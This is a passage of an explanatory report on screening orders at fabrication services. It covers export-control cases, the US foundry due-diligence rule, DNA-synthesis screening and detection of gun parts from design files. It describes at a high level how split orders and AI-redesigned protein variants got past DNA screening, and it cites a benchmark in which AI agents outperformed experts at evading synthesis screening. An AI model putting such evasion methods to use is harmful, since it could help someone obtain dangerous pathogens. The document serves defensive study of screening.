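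In their defence, the firms said they had believed the petrochemical explanation and had consulted the government. Customs dropped its charges against two men later in 1990. A parliamentary committee and then a judicial inquiry under Sir Richard Scott examined the affair, but people still disagree about how much officials and managers knew before the seizure. In his 1996 report, Scott criticised the wartime legislation on which British export controls still rested. The Export Control Act 2002 replaced that legislation.

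Someone at Walter Somers became suspicious and the firm took its concern to the authorities, which is much of what a red-flag procedure requires. But if a seller asks whether tubes need a licence without explaining why it is worried, the answer can be accurate and still be useless. A service that refers an order to the government should put its suspicion and the evidence in writing, and hold the order until the government answers that specific concern.

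### Centrifuge parts from Malaysia

Scomi Precision Engineering, a machining company near Kuala Lumpur, shipped four consignments of metal components to a Dubai trading company between December 2002 and August 2003. The components were parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and were bound for Libya. Scomi understood that they were for the oil and gas industry. The buyers belonged to the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology to several countries.

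American and British intelligence agencies were already watching the network. In October 2003, authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship to an Italian port and found components in crates marked with Scomi's name. President George W. Bush described the Malaysian factory's role in a speech in February 2004.

Scomi said it had not known what the parts were for. The Malaysian police accepted this in a report published that month, noting that the components were semi-finished and could have had other uses. The report also described circumstances that look suspicious in hindsight. A middleman had arranged for a Swiss engineer to consult on the order at the factory, and the engineer left with the drawings. The buyer was also a trading company, so the parts were presumably going to someone else.

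Malaysia did not prosecute Scomi. Critics questioned the police's independence because the prime minister's son was a major shareholder in the parent company. People still disagree about whether a competent machining firm should have recognised the work or at least asked more about it. In April 2004, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every member state to control exports that could help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on strategic exports at the time and passed one in 2010.

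### Chips for Sophgo

The Taiwanese company TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker. It fabricates chips from its customers' designs, much as a machine shop makes parts from uploaded drawings. In 2023 and 2024, it made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made component inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that American export controls had cut off from TSMC in 2020.

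In a 2026 letter to BIS, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, puts the value of Sophgo's orders at roughly $500 million. He alleges that Sophgo acted as a front for Huawei, presenting the chips as its own products and supplying Huawei with millions of them. These claims come from a politician pressing for stronger enforcement, and Sophgo has denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

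TSMC has said that it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 and that a foundry, which makes chips for other companies, has limited ability to see who ends up using them. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which BIS added to the Entity List in January 2025. According to Moolenaar, TSMC could face a $1 billion penalty. It is still unclear whether TSMC had good reason to suspect the orders at the time.

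The size of the orders might have justified closer inquiry. TSMC had also made an AI processor for Huawei before the ban, so it may have had an old design to compare with Sophgo's. However, BIS acknowledges that contracts could bar a foundry from analysing a customer's confidential design file, and that a foundry free to examine the file may still struggle to judge the chip's performance. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also describes how hard it was for foundries to detect customers' misstatements.

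### A rule that does not rely on the customer's word

BIS responded with the Foundry Due Diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31.

Before then, foundries mostly relied on the customer's description and on red flags. One flag applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory used in AI processors. BIS found that some chips with fewer transistors could still be powerful enough to need a licence, and the flag didn't help foundries identify them. Another company might also package a chip after it left the foundry, which could change the finished product's capabilities. BIS concluded that a customer's attestation was not enough by itself.

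The rule works as follows:

1. The foundry checks how it will make the chip. The rule covers logic chips made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process, or with transistors that are not flat. The foundry knows this without asking anyone.
2. If the chip is covered, the foundry must presume that it is a controlled chip for data centres. In the original rule, this meant that it needed a licence for any destination in the world.
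3. The foundry can rebut the presumption by showing that an accepted party has vouched for the chip.
4. If it cannot, it must meet all the licence requirements for a controlled chip.

There are three ways to rebut the presumption. The simplest is for the chip to come from an approved or authorised designer. BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Boeing, after government vetting. An authorised designer has not yet gone through that vetting. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to supply information for the foundry to pass on to BIS.

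The foundry can also package the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or one of 24 approved packaging companies can make the same attestation. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises in stages to 40 billion by 2029. TSMC is an approved packager, so BIS evidently did not see the Sophgo affair as a reason to distrust TSMC's measurements. In each case, the evidence comes from a party that BIS has vetted or can hold responsible, or from someone who has handled the finished product.

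Foundries must also complete a vetting form for each authorised designer. It covers whether the company is legitimate, whether it or anyone else in the transaction matches a government screening list, and whether there are general warning signs, such as a party that seems to be overpaying. Any concern the foundry cannot resolve counts as a red flag. Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the forms, with the names of the products and the quantities sold. BIS put this duty on foundries because there are few of them and many more designers and packagers.

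Authorised status was temporary from the start. Designers originally had until April 13, 2026 to apply for full approval, after which an applicant could remain authorised for only 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, 2026, partly to give BIS more time to process applications.

### What changed in November 2026

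The rule's legal status was uncertain for much of its first two years. The worldwide licence requirement behind it came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate regulation that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In an August 2026 letter, Moolenaar warned that foundries might conclude that the due-diligence requirements had lapsed too, although as far as the committee knew, foundries were still following them.

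BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement but kept the presumption. Licence requirements now depend on the chip's destination and on who owns the recipient. BIS also reduced the ways to rebut the presumption for designers in places where controlled chips need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, a foundry has to check both the designer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters.

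An article in the Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), reports that attestations by foundries and packagers no longer help designers that are based in, or have a parent based in, China, Russia or other countries in the groups BIS considers risky. The same applies to designers located in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These companies can rebut the presumption only through designer status. The 2025 rule barred companies with Chinese parents from the approved list, so a licence is presumably their only option.

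The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported on November 20, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC would stop making some chips at 16 nanometres and below unless customers obtained American licences. Chinese designers would mostly have to use older processes.

The change makes the rule stricter for designers in the affected countries. Under the 2025 version, a small chip could go ahead whoever had designed it, provided a trusted company had counted the transistors. An accurate count is no longer enough for these designers, evidently because BIS decided that it also needed to examine who was ordering. This burdens honest small designers in places like Singapore, who must now apply for approval or a licence even for modest chips.

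### Could a machine shop presume that everything is controlled?

The paperwork seems manageable. BIS estimated that the 2025 rule would produce 1,704 extra submissions a year and take 385 hours in total, or just under 14 minutes each. At that rate, vetting each of Xometry's 81,821 active buyers once would take about 18,500 hours, or roughly ten people working full-time for a year. Vetting them every quarter would take about forty people. BIS's figure covers routine paperwork and probably leaves out most of the work of investigating a doubtful customer, but a large platform could still do something like this. A two-person shop could too, if it had only a few dozen regular customers.

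The greater difficulty is that a machine shop has nothing comparable to measure. A foundry knows which process it is using, and a packager can estimate how many transistors are in the finished product. A machine shop can measure a clamp to a hundredth of a millimetre without learning whether its designer meant it for a fighter jet. The shop would have to rebut the presumption with the customer's own statement, which BIS decided not to rely on for chips. The presumption would delay honest customers without stopping those willing to provide a false statement.

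Chipmakers complained that the presumption covered too much. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, a foundry's own test chips, and prototype runs in which several customers share a wafer and each design yields only a few hundred chips. It also pointed out that a packager might have to attest to a finished product before receiving the parts. The association represents the companies that bear the cost, but its objections are practical, and they would apply more strongly to contract manufacturers that make many prototypes and small batches.

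A machine shop also could not safely adopt the exemption for small quantities. Exempting a few hundred prototype chips may do little harm, because they are too few to train a large AI model. But an exemption for small orders would have let through Quicksilver's job, which did its damage once the drawings reached China, even though the parts were for a single prototype satellite.

A narrower presumption would work better. A service could treat every uploaded drawing as controlled until the customer has classified it, and in the meantime send it only to domestic suppliers and servers. It would still have to check that everyone who can open the file is allowed to see it. Most customers could answer quickly, and until they did, their quotes would be slower or more expensive. This rule would have prevented the transfers at Quickparts if the software had enforced it. Quicksilver had been told in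 writing that the drawings were controlled and sent them anyway, so staff should need a second person's approval to override the block.

When a customer may be lying, the service could presume that an order is controlled if it can verify the feature that triggers the presumption and someone other than the buyer can provide evidence to rebut it. Corrosion-resistant valve bodies are a reasonable candidate because the shop knows the alloy and the type of part, and the chemical plant can confirm that it is expecting them. An aluminium bracket has no such feature, and presuming that every bracket is controlled would mostly produce false alarms.

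### What the cases share

The manufacturer's own screening did not stop the order in any of these cases. Customers exposed Quicksilver and Quickparts, governments intercepted the British tubes and the Malaysian centrifuge parts, and an outside laboratory found the TSMC component. Discovery took about ten months from Scomi's first shipment and more than two years from Quicksilver's satellite job, so a service that waits for complaints will learn about its mistakes long after it has shipped the goods.

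The manufacturers usually had some relevant information. Quicksilver and Rapid Cut had the export notices, Quickparts had a customer's warning, and managers at Walter Somers had their own doubts. At Scomi and TSMC the signs were weaker, and an honest reviewer might have accepted the explanations. Better record-keeping and escalation would probably have stopped the American drawings from leaving the country, but it is much less certain that they would have exposed the Khan network's order.

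These five cases cannot show how often harmful orders get through, and they are not typical of the orders that do. Quicksilver and Quickparts came to light because honest customers had reason to complain, but a customer who means harm has no reason to report the manufacturer. The tubes and centrifuge parts belonged to large state weapons programmes, the kind intelligence agencies watch, and the Huawei processor was a commercial product that a laboratory could obtain and take apart. Nobody is likely to trace a single machined part, bought by an individual and used once, back to the shop that made it.

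Orders that manufacturers refused are missing too, because manufacturers seldom publicize refusals. Without them, no one can say how well any particular warning sign works. A trading company in Dubai looks suspicious in the Scomi case, but many thousands of harmless orders must have passed through similar companies, and a rule based on that sign alone could hold them all. Researchers could get better evidence by sending test orders and counting how many get through, as they have done with companies that make DNA.

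## What has the gene-synthesis industry learned about screening orders?

Companies that make DNA to order have checked for harmful orders since the 2000s, and outsiders have bought DNA from them to test the checks. Few other fabrication services have a comparable public record. A customer uploads a string of letters, each standing for one of the four kinds of chemical unit (nucleotides) that make up DNA, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), which the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) wrote after workshops with the industry.

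Most customers want DNA for medicine, farming or basic research, but someone could order the DNA of a dangerous virus and use it to make the virus. Scientists first produced an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, when they made poliovirus for more than $10 per nucleotide. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) notes that the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold. Cheaper DNA makes screening relatively more expensive, because an expert's time costs as much as ever.

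### How a company screens an order

In 2009 a group of manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common screening protocol. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft of its own advice the same year, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), and a final version in 2010. Both were voluntary. The details have changed since then, but a company that follows current good practice takes roughly these steps:

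1. It collects the customer's name, institution, address, phone number and email, and confirms the customer's identity. Some companies receive so many orders that only software can do this every time.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA that could contribute to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.
3. If the software finds a match, a specialist usually reviews it, because many matches turn out to be harmless.
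4. If the match is real, the company checks that the customer has a legitimate and peaceful need for the DNA. It may call the biosafety officer at the customer's institution.
5. It ships the order if the answers are satisfactory. If it cannot verify the customer, it declines, and it reports suspicious orders to the authorities.
6. It keeps records of the order, so that investigators can later trace the DNA to whoever bought it.

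The first and fourth steps both screen the customer, but the fourth takes much more work. Confirming an identity can take only an email or matching an address to a university. Establishing a legitimate need takes a conversation, and EBRC found that the evidence customers provide varies widely in quality and detail. Companies therefore check identity on every order and legitimacy only on the few that contain a sequence of concern.

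The matching in step two has mostly followed a "best match" rule. Software splits the order into overlapping stretches, called windows, and finds the known sequence that each one most resembles. If the closest match belongs to a regulated organism, the software flags the order. The rule is simple but crude, because regulated bacteria contain many harmless genes and some hazardous sequences come from organisms that no government regulates. Under the 2024 American rules, companies could exempt sequences that matched but posed no known risk, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

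HHS (2023) revised its guidance to extend duties beyond manufacturers to everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA and RNA, including customers and the makers of benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. It also called for screening to expand beyond lists of regulated organisms towards any sequence known to make something more infectious or toxic.

### Two test purchases

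In 2006, a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA, and the supplier sent it to a private address (Berman, 2026, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*). The fragment was only 78 letters of a virus that has about 186,000, so it was harmless on its own, but neither its sequence nor the home address stopped the order. Screening under the guidance HHS issued in 2010 would not necessarily have caught it either, because the guidance set the screening window at 200 letters.

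A much larger test became public in 2024. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Together, the fragments were enough to generate the virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Baum and colleagues attribute the result to the order being split, because no company could know that others were supplying the remaining pieces.

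The researchers designed these orders to test a known weakness, so the result does not mean that 95% of harmful orders get through. It also does not show which step failed at each company. One supplier may have failed to recognise its fragment, while another may have recognised it and decided that the customer seemed respectable. Esvelt also helped develop SecureDNA, a screening system that would benefit from evidence that existing screening is poor. But the orders and deliveries were real, and even on a generous reading, a determined buyer could defeat the system without deceiving any single supplier very badly.

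The test also shows why a company's own performance can be a poor guide to the industry's safety. IGSC members account for an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, but none of them can detect a split order if each examines its orders in isolation.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a funder in this area. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. The second goal is probably much harder, because a supplier can adopt a screening procedure in a few months but will learn whether it works only if someone tries to get past it.

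### Proteins redesigned by AI

Screening for similar sequences relies on dangerous sequences resembling one another. Much of DNA's function comes from the proteins it encodes, and two proteins can do the same job even if their sequences differ a great deal. AI design tools are good at finding such alternatives. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a harmless example, a working fluorescent protein designed by AI that shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. Such a tool might also be able to do this for a toxin.

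Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several screening organisations used openly available AI software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). They then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs, which handled the original proteins well but did not reliably detect the variants.

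The researchers told the software's developers about the weakness before publishing, and several developers patched their programs, so suppliers had better screening by the time the public learned about it. The patched programs caught about 97% of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to work. The researchers also restricted access to the most sensitive data and methods, much as computer-security researchers withhold details of a software flaw.

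This work was done entirely on computers. Nobody made the proteins, so the judgement about which variants would work rested on predicted structures, and many variants might have done nothing in a laboratory. That makes the original misses somewhat less alarming, but it also makes the 97% figure less certain, because the predictions could be wrong about which variants mattered. Even if the figure is right, a buyer who can generate thousands of variants may need only one of the remaining 3% to work.

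AI agents are also now good at this kind of task. Chan and colleagues cite a benchmark called ABC-Bench, in which every agent tested beat the median human expert on tasks that included evading synthesis screening. But they report that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory validation. The immediate worry is disguised versions of known hazards, and screening software can still catch many of these if its developers keep testing it. In early 2025, EBRC recommended that suppliers and developers test it regularly.

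### Matching an order without reading it

Suppliers could detect more split orders if they shared order data, but customers often regard their sequences as trade secrets. The database of dangerous sequences is also sensitive, because anyone who could read it would learn which sequences are flagged. SecureDNA, a free screening service from a Swiss non-profit foundation, uses cryptography to check customers' sequences against its database without revealing either.

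The developers start with the sequences that scientists and regulators want to control and cut them into windows of 30 or 42 nucleotides. They add variants they predict would still function, then remove every window that also occurs in a harmless organism or a common laboratory tool. The remaining windows form the database, so an order that contains any of them matches something found only in a controlled sequence or one of its variants.

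The supplier's software cuts each order into windows of the same lengths. It could then scramble each window with a hash, a one-way function that always turns the same input into the same output, and send the results to a database that had been scrambled in the same way. However, there are few enough possible short sequences that a computer could scramble them all and look up the answers. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key, κ, which neither the supplier nor the database holds:

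1. The supplier converts a window *s* into a mathematical value *M(s)* and disguises it with a random number.
2. Separate computers called keyservers apply κ to the disguised value and send it back. They never see *s*.
3. The supplier removes its random number, which leaves a version of *s* scrambled with κ.
4. The supplier sends that result to the database, whose entries have gone through the same process. The database looks for identical values and replies "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

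If there is no match, the database receives little information beyond the length of the order. Five keyservers each hold a share of the key, and any three can process a query, so a thief would have to break into three of them before the shares change, which happens every week or two. The keyservers also limit how fast anyone can submit queries, which prevents a dishonest supplier from reconstructing the database by guessing. The supplier receives a signed, dated certificate showing which version of the database it used, and could show this to a regulator.

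Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces, totalling 67 million nucleotides, that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have denied 0.27% of them unless the customer had special authorisation. Most of these contained controlled sequences, and only 30, or about one in 5,000 orders, were mistakes. All 30 came from relatives of controlled viruses, or from laboratory mutants, that were missing from the public databases. SecureDNA missed none of the controlled sequences in the sample.

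These are good results, but they come from the developers, and the sample consisted of ordinary orders, so they provide little evidence of how the system would handle someone trying to deceive it. The developers also count a "mistake" only when the software misidentifies a sequence. Presumably almost everyone who ordered the several hundred correctly identified sequences was a legitimate researcher, so nearly all the denials were still false alarms that a more accurate sequence screen could not have prevented.

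### Exemption tokens

SecureDNA uses exemption tokens for those researchers. Suppose a laboratory needs DNA from the 1918 virus for work on an influenza vaccine. A researcher selects the virus from a menu and sends a request to the institution's biosafety officer, who already decides which organisms the laboratory may handle. The officer signs a digital token, using a certificate from a higher authority. The researcher attaches the token to an order and proves their identity with a physical security key or a code from an authentication app. The database then ignores matches to the 1918 virus, but only for that researcher or laboratory and only for the sequences on the token.

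The laboratory gets its DNA without the supplier's staff having to investigate the laboratory each time. For laboratory-wide tokens, the supplier must ship to the laboratory's registered address. Every exempted order also triggers a notice to the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact, so a thief would struggle to use a stolen token unnoticed. The developers expect about 50 requests for authorisation a day worldwide, compared with about four wrongful denials.

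Tokens move the decision to people who know the customer, but they still require trusting somebody. A careless biosafety officer could approve too much, and a researcher with bad intentions may hold a valid token. Independent scientists and start-ups may have no biosafety officer, although commercial services offer this kind of approval.

SecureDNA can also look for orders split across suppliers. Its database records which controlled windows suppliers have asked about and which supplier sent each query, but not the customer's identity. If the pieces of one virus begin to accumulate across several suppliers, the system can warn them, and they can then demand proof of authorisation for the rest. The warning will sometimes be ambiguous, since unrelated laboratories studying the same virus could produce a similar pattern. The method also works only if most suppliers take part, because the database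 doesn't record pieces bought from those that don't.

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

American policy has become stricter over time, with one long interruption.

| Year | Measure | Who has to follow it | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | IGSC protocol | Members of the consortium | Common checks on sequences and customers |
| 2010 | HHS guidance | Nobody; it was voluntary | Federal advice for makers of double-stranded DNA |
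| 2023 | Revised HHS guidance | Nobody; it was voluntary | Advice for customers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines |
| 2024 | White House framework | Researchers with federal life-science funding | They could buy only from suppliers that declared they complied |
| 2026 | National policy | Researchers with federal life-science funding | Government tests of screening software, a list of approved suppliers, and penalties |

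The White House published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024. Its main requirements took effect on April 26, 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to revise or replace the framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the path forward after that order as uncertain. Suppliers that had invested in meeting the framework did not know whether it would last.

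The replacement appeared on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out its main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The requirements will take effect in stages until October 2027.

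The biggest change from 2024 is that suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and send test orders to screening programs and suppliers. HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, even if only one researcher was responsible.

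Under a separate rule, new benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has approved. Machines already in laboratories are exempt. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper article that draws on reporting by *Science*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University on this gap. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to.

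In the same article, Esvelt welcomes the policy but worries that a 50-nucleotide threshold still leaves room for split orders. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties conditional on funding. Without that money, suppliers may have to wait for the verified screening programs they are supposed to use.

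Other governments are moving in the same direction. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission has included gene-synthesis screening in its proposed biotechnology legislation, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. The proposal would bind companies only after the European Parliament and the member states adopted it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes a similar effort in New Zealand and suggests that American rules may spread by themselves because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

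### Should the law require screening?

On June 3, 2026, a group of scientists, technologists and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA manufacturers have a commercial reason to want regulation, because careful screening takes staff and time, and a competitor that skips it can offer lower prices and faster delivery.

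Voluntary screening may also offer limited protection even when coverage is high, because a person planning harm needs only one supplier that doesn't check. The November policy only partly closes this gap. It does not cover private companies, individuals or privately funded laboratories, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy, as Trump did with the 2024 framework. ARI (2025) warned that this kind of reversal would weaken the incentive to invest in screening.

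One argument for leaving screening voluntary is that the industry built a common protocol and came to cover most of the market without any law. Its members can also revise their methods as soon as the technology changes, whereas a statute that fixed the length of a screening window or a method of matching could be out of date within a few years. Under such a law, suppliers might do only what it required and stop looking for new weaknesses. Hopkins lists another risk, regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. For example, large suppliers could support requirements that small competitors cannot afford.

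Most of these are objections to a badly written law. Congress could impose the duty to screen and leave the technical details to an agency that reviews them regularly. NTI recommends roughly this, with the Commerce Department writing binding rules within a year of enactment and reviewing them every two years. The cost argument has also weakened. SecureDNA is free, and its developers estimate that most suppliers would need only a $2,000 desktop computer to run it, although following up a match still takes staff time.

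Traceability is another reason to require records, even from suppliers that screen well. The letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprints in full, argues that records would let investigators trace a threat that evaded screening, including one made from sequences that looked harmless in isolation. The prospect of being traced might also deter some buyers. But records do little to help once a pandemic has begun, so they can only supplement refusals.

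On balance, the evidence supports a legal duty to screen, but that duty alone would not have changed the 2024 result much. Some of the 36 companies that shipped were presumably already screening, and if the law had required them to continue, each would still have seen only part of a split order. To catch split orders, a law would also have to get suppliers to pool some information, which they could do through SecureDNA or a similar system without exposing their customers.

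Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening beyond federally funded research. Congress had passed neither when NTI published its article on November 12. If they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The article recommends that the sponsors merge the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress.

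### What would work in a machine shop?

Checking every customer's identity and investigating only the doubtful orders would suit almost any fabrication service and keep screening costs down. The investigations would be harder than in gene synthesis, because a university laboratory usually has a biosafety officer who knows what it is allowed to do, while a trading company that buys valve bodies has nobody equivalent.

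Shared lists would also help, especially small shops that cannot afford to compile their own. The DNA industry's experience suggests that agreeing to have a list is easier than agreeing on how to run it. EBRC's workshops raised unresolved questions about who would decide what goes into a common database and who would pay to maintain it. Participants also disagreed about how to balance security against access. A database of controlled machine parts would face the same disputes, and its drawings would be technical data that many shops could not lawfully receive.

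For years, gene-synthesis suppliers had no way to measure how well their screening worked. NIST has now built a common set of test sequences, and Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* describes how researchers used it to compare screening programs. Machine shops could use something similar, such as a set of harmless test drawings, some that a good screen should hold and some that it should release. Without a common test, a customer or regulator can't tell a careful service from one that only claims to be careful.

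Dangerous DNA is easier to recognise than most dangerous machined parts. Baum and colleagues found that nearly every controlled virus contained thousands of short stretches of sequence that occur in nothing else. A supplier can therefore recognise a piece of the virus without knowing who ordered it or why. Most machined parts have no such signature, and a customer can change a dimension slightly without affecting how the part works. Screening by shape may still help with the exceptions, such as certain firearm components.

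Split orders are also harder to recognise when the parts are metal. A virus has a known genome, so a screener can use a database to tell which pieces belong to it and which are still missing. Most devices have no such public parts list, and the same bracket might fit thousands of machines. A platform would have to work from other evidence, such as parts that fit together or accounts that share a delivery address.

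Exemption tokens could work well for goods that already require a licence. A firearms authority could give a licensed manufacturer a signed token that covers particular components and a registered address, and any shop could verify it in seconds. A defence contractor with an export licence for a specific part and destination could get a similar token. No authority approves buyers of ordinary brackets in advance, so nobody could sign a token for them.

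## Can software recognise a weapon part or controlled item from a design file?

Software can recognise some weapon parts from a design file if somebody has already catalogued the design. Determining an unfamiliar part's purpose is much harder, and often impossible. Most published tests concern firearm components, which have more distinctive shapes than most printed or machined parts. Several American states have been deciding whether to require machines to block the production of firearm components.

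### Matching and classifying

One approach is to compare the customer's file with a library of known parts. The Danish company Create It REAL announced an early version, which Vice's *New Software Will Prevent You From Accidentally Printing a Gun* describes as checking each component against a database of firearm parts. Comparing file hashes is quickest, but it recognises only exact copies, so comparing the shapes themselves is more useful.

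Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* tests a shape comparison called a geometric signature. The software calculates the overtones at which the part's surface would ring if it were a bell. It does this by finding the numbers λ for which the equation −Δ*f* = λ*f* has a solution, where *f* is a pattern of vibration on the surface and Δ, the Laplace–Beltrami operator, measures how sharply that pattern bends. These numbers depend on the part's shape but not its position or orientation, so the software can compare them with those of known devices.

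The other approach is to train a classifier on files that people have labelled as weapon parts or harmless objects. The Columbia researchers tried two kinds. One samples points across the part's surface, and the other draws the part from many angles and sorts the pictures much as ordinary photo software would. A classifier gives each file a score, and the service decides how high a score triggers a hold.

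A library of known weapon designs needs constant updating. Benjumea-Bellott, Torregrosa-Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *LEOPARD*, count more than 20,000 firearm designs on a single website and note that new ones appear daily. A classifier needs many examples of both harmful and harmless parts, and the harmless ones should preferably resemble what the service normally makes. Otherwise it will learn to distinguish guns from household objects such as teapots but struggle with mechanical parts such as brackets.

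Both approaches work best with the complete 3D model, which a fabrication service usually receives with the request for a quote. A service can also check later, and *C3PO* (2018) proposes two ways for a printer to do this. Software can turn the printer's instructions back into images before printing starts, or cameras can record the object from three sides during printing and the printer can stop once the software identifies a weapon with sufficient confidence. *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018) likewise trains a classifier on greyscale views of the object. Checking the file first avoids wasting material and lets the service question the customer before production begins.

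### How accurate is it?

The Columbia researchers began with 28 designs for machine-gun conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic pistol fire automatically. They altered the files as someone trying to avoid detection might, which produced about 9,200 device files, and added 4,400 harmless ones. They set aside roughly 4,000 device files and 1,000 harmless files for the test.

| Method | Score (AUC) | Time per file |
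|---|---|---|
| Geometric signature | 1.0000 | 107 milliseconds |
| Classifier using pictures | 0.9989 | 119 milliseconds |
| Classifier using surface points | 0.9938 | 46 milliseconds |
| File hash | 0.50 | 1 millisecond |

AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen device a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless file. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The geometric signature missed two of the roughly 4,000 devices and raised no false alarms.

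These results are impressive for a small team using one laptop, but the tests were narrow. All the device files came from the same 28 designs, and the researchers state that their detectors would miss a genuinely new one. The harmless files included scans of everyday objects, which are probably easier to tell from a gun part than the pins, levers and housings that a machine shop routinely makes. A thousand harmless files is also a small sample. A detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless files would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a thousand, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

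The researchers acknowledge most of this. They think a working system should wrongly flag fewer than one harmless file in 10,000 and miss fewer than one device in 1,000. They also think that guaranteeing this would take datasets 10 to 100 times larger, and they have no doubt that they could reach those rates.

Commercial products are harder to judge. *Daring AM* describes 3D GUN'T, from Print&Go, and an algorithm that the printer-management platform 3DPrinterOS is developing with Montclair State University. Neither appears to have a published error rate. Fabbaloo's *3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University Partner to Detect 3D Printed Gun Parts* suggests that catching 90% of gun parts would be pretty good, but that the false-alarm rate matters too. A service considering such a product should ask for its detection rate, its false-alarm rate and a description of the test files.

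Recognising parts in photographs is a different task, and the published results are weaker. Benjumea-Bellott and colleagues trained detectors on 75,000 computer-generated images and tested them on pictures of real printed components. At best, 91.9% of the objects the software flagged were gun parts, so about one alarm in twelve was wrong. They intended the detectors for security checks at transport hubs, but a fabrication service could put a similar camera at the packing bench. Gun parts would be far rarer there than in the test pictures, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

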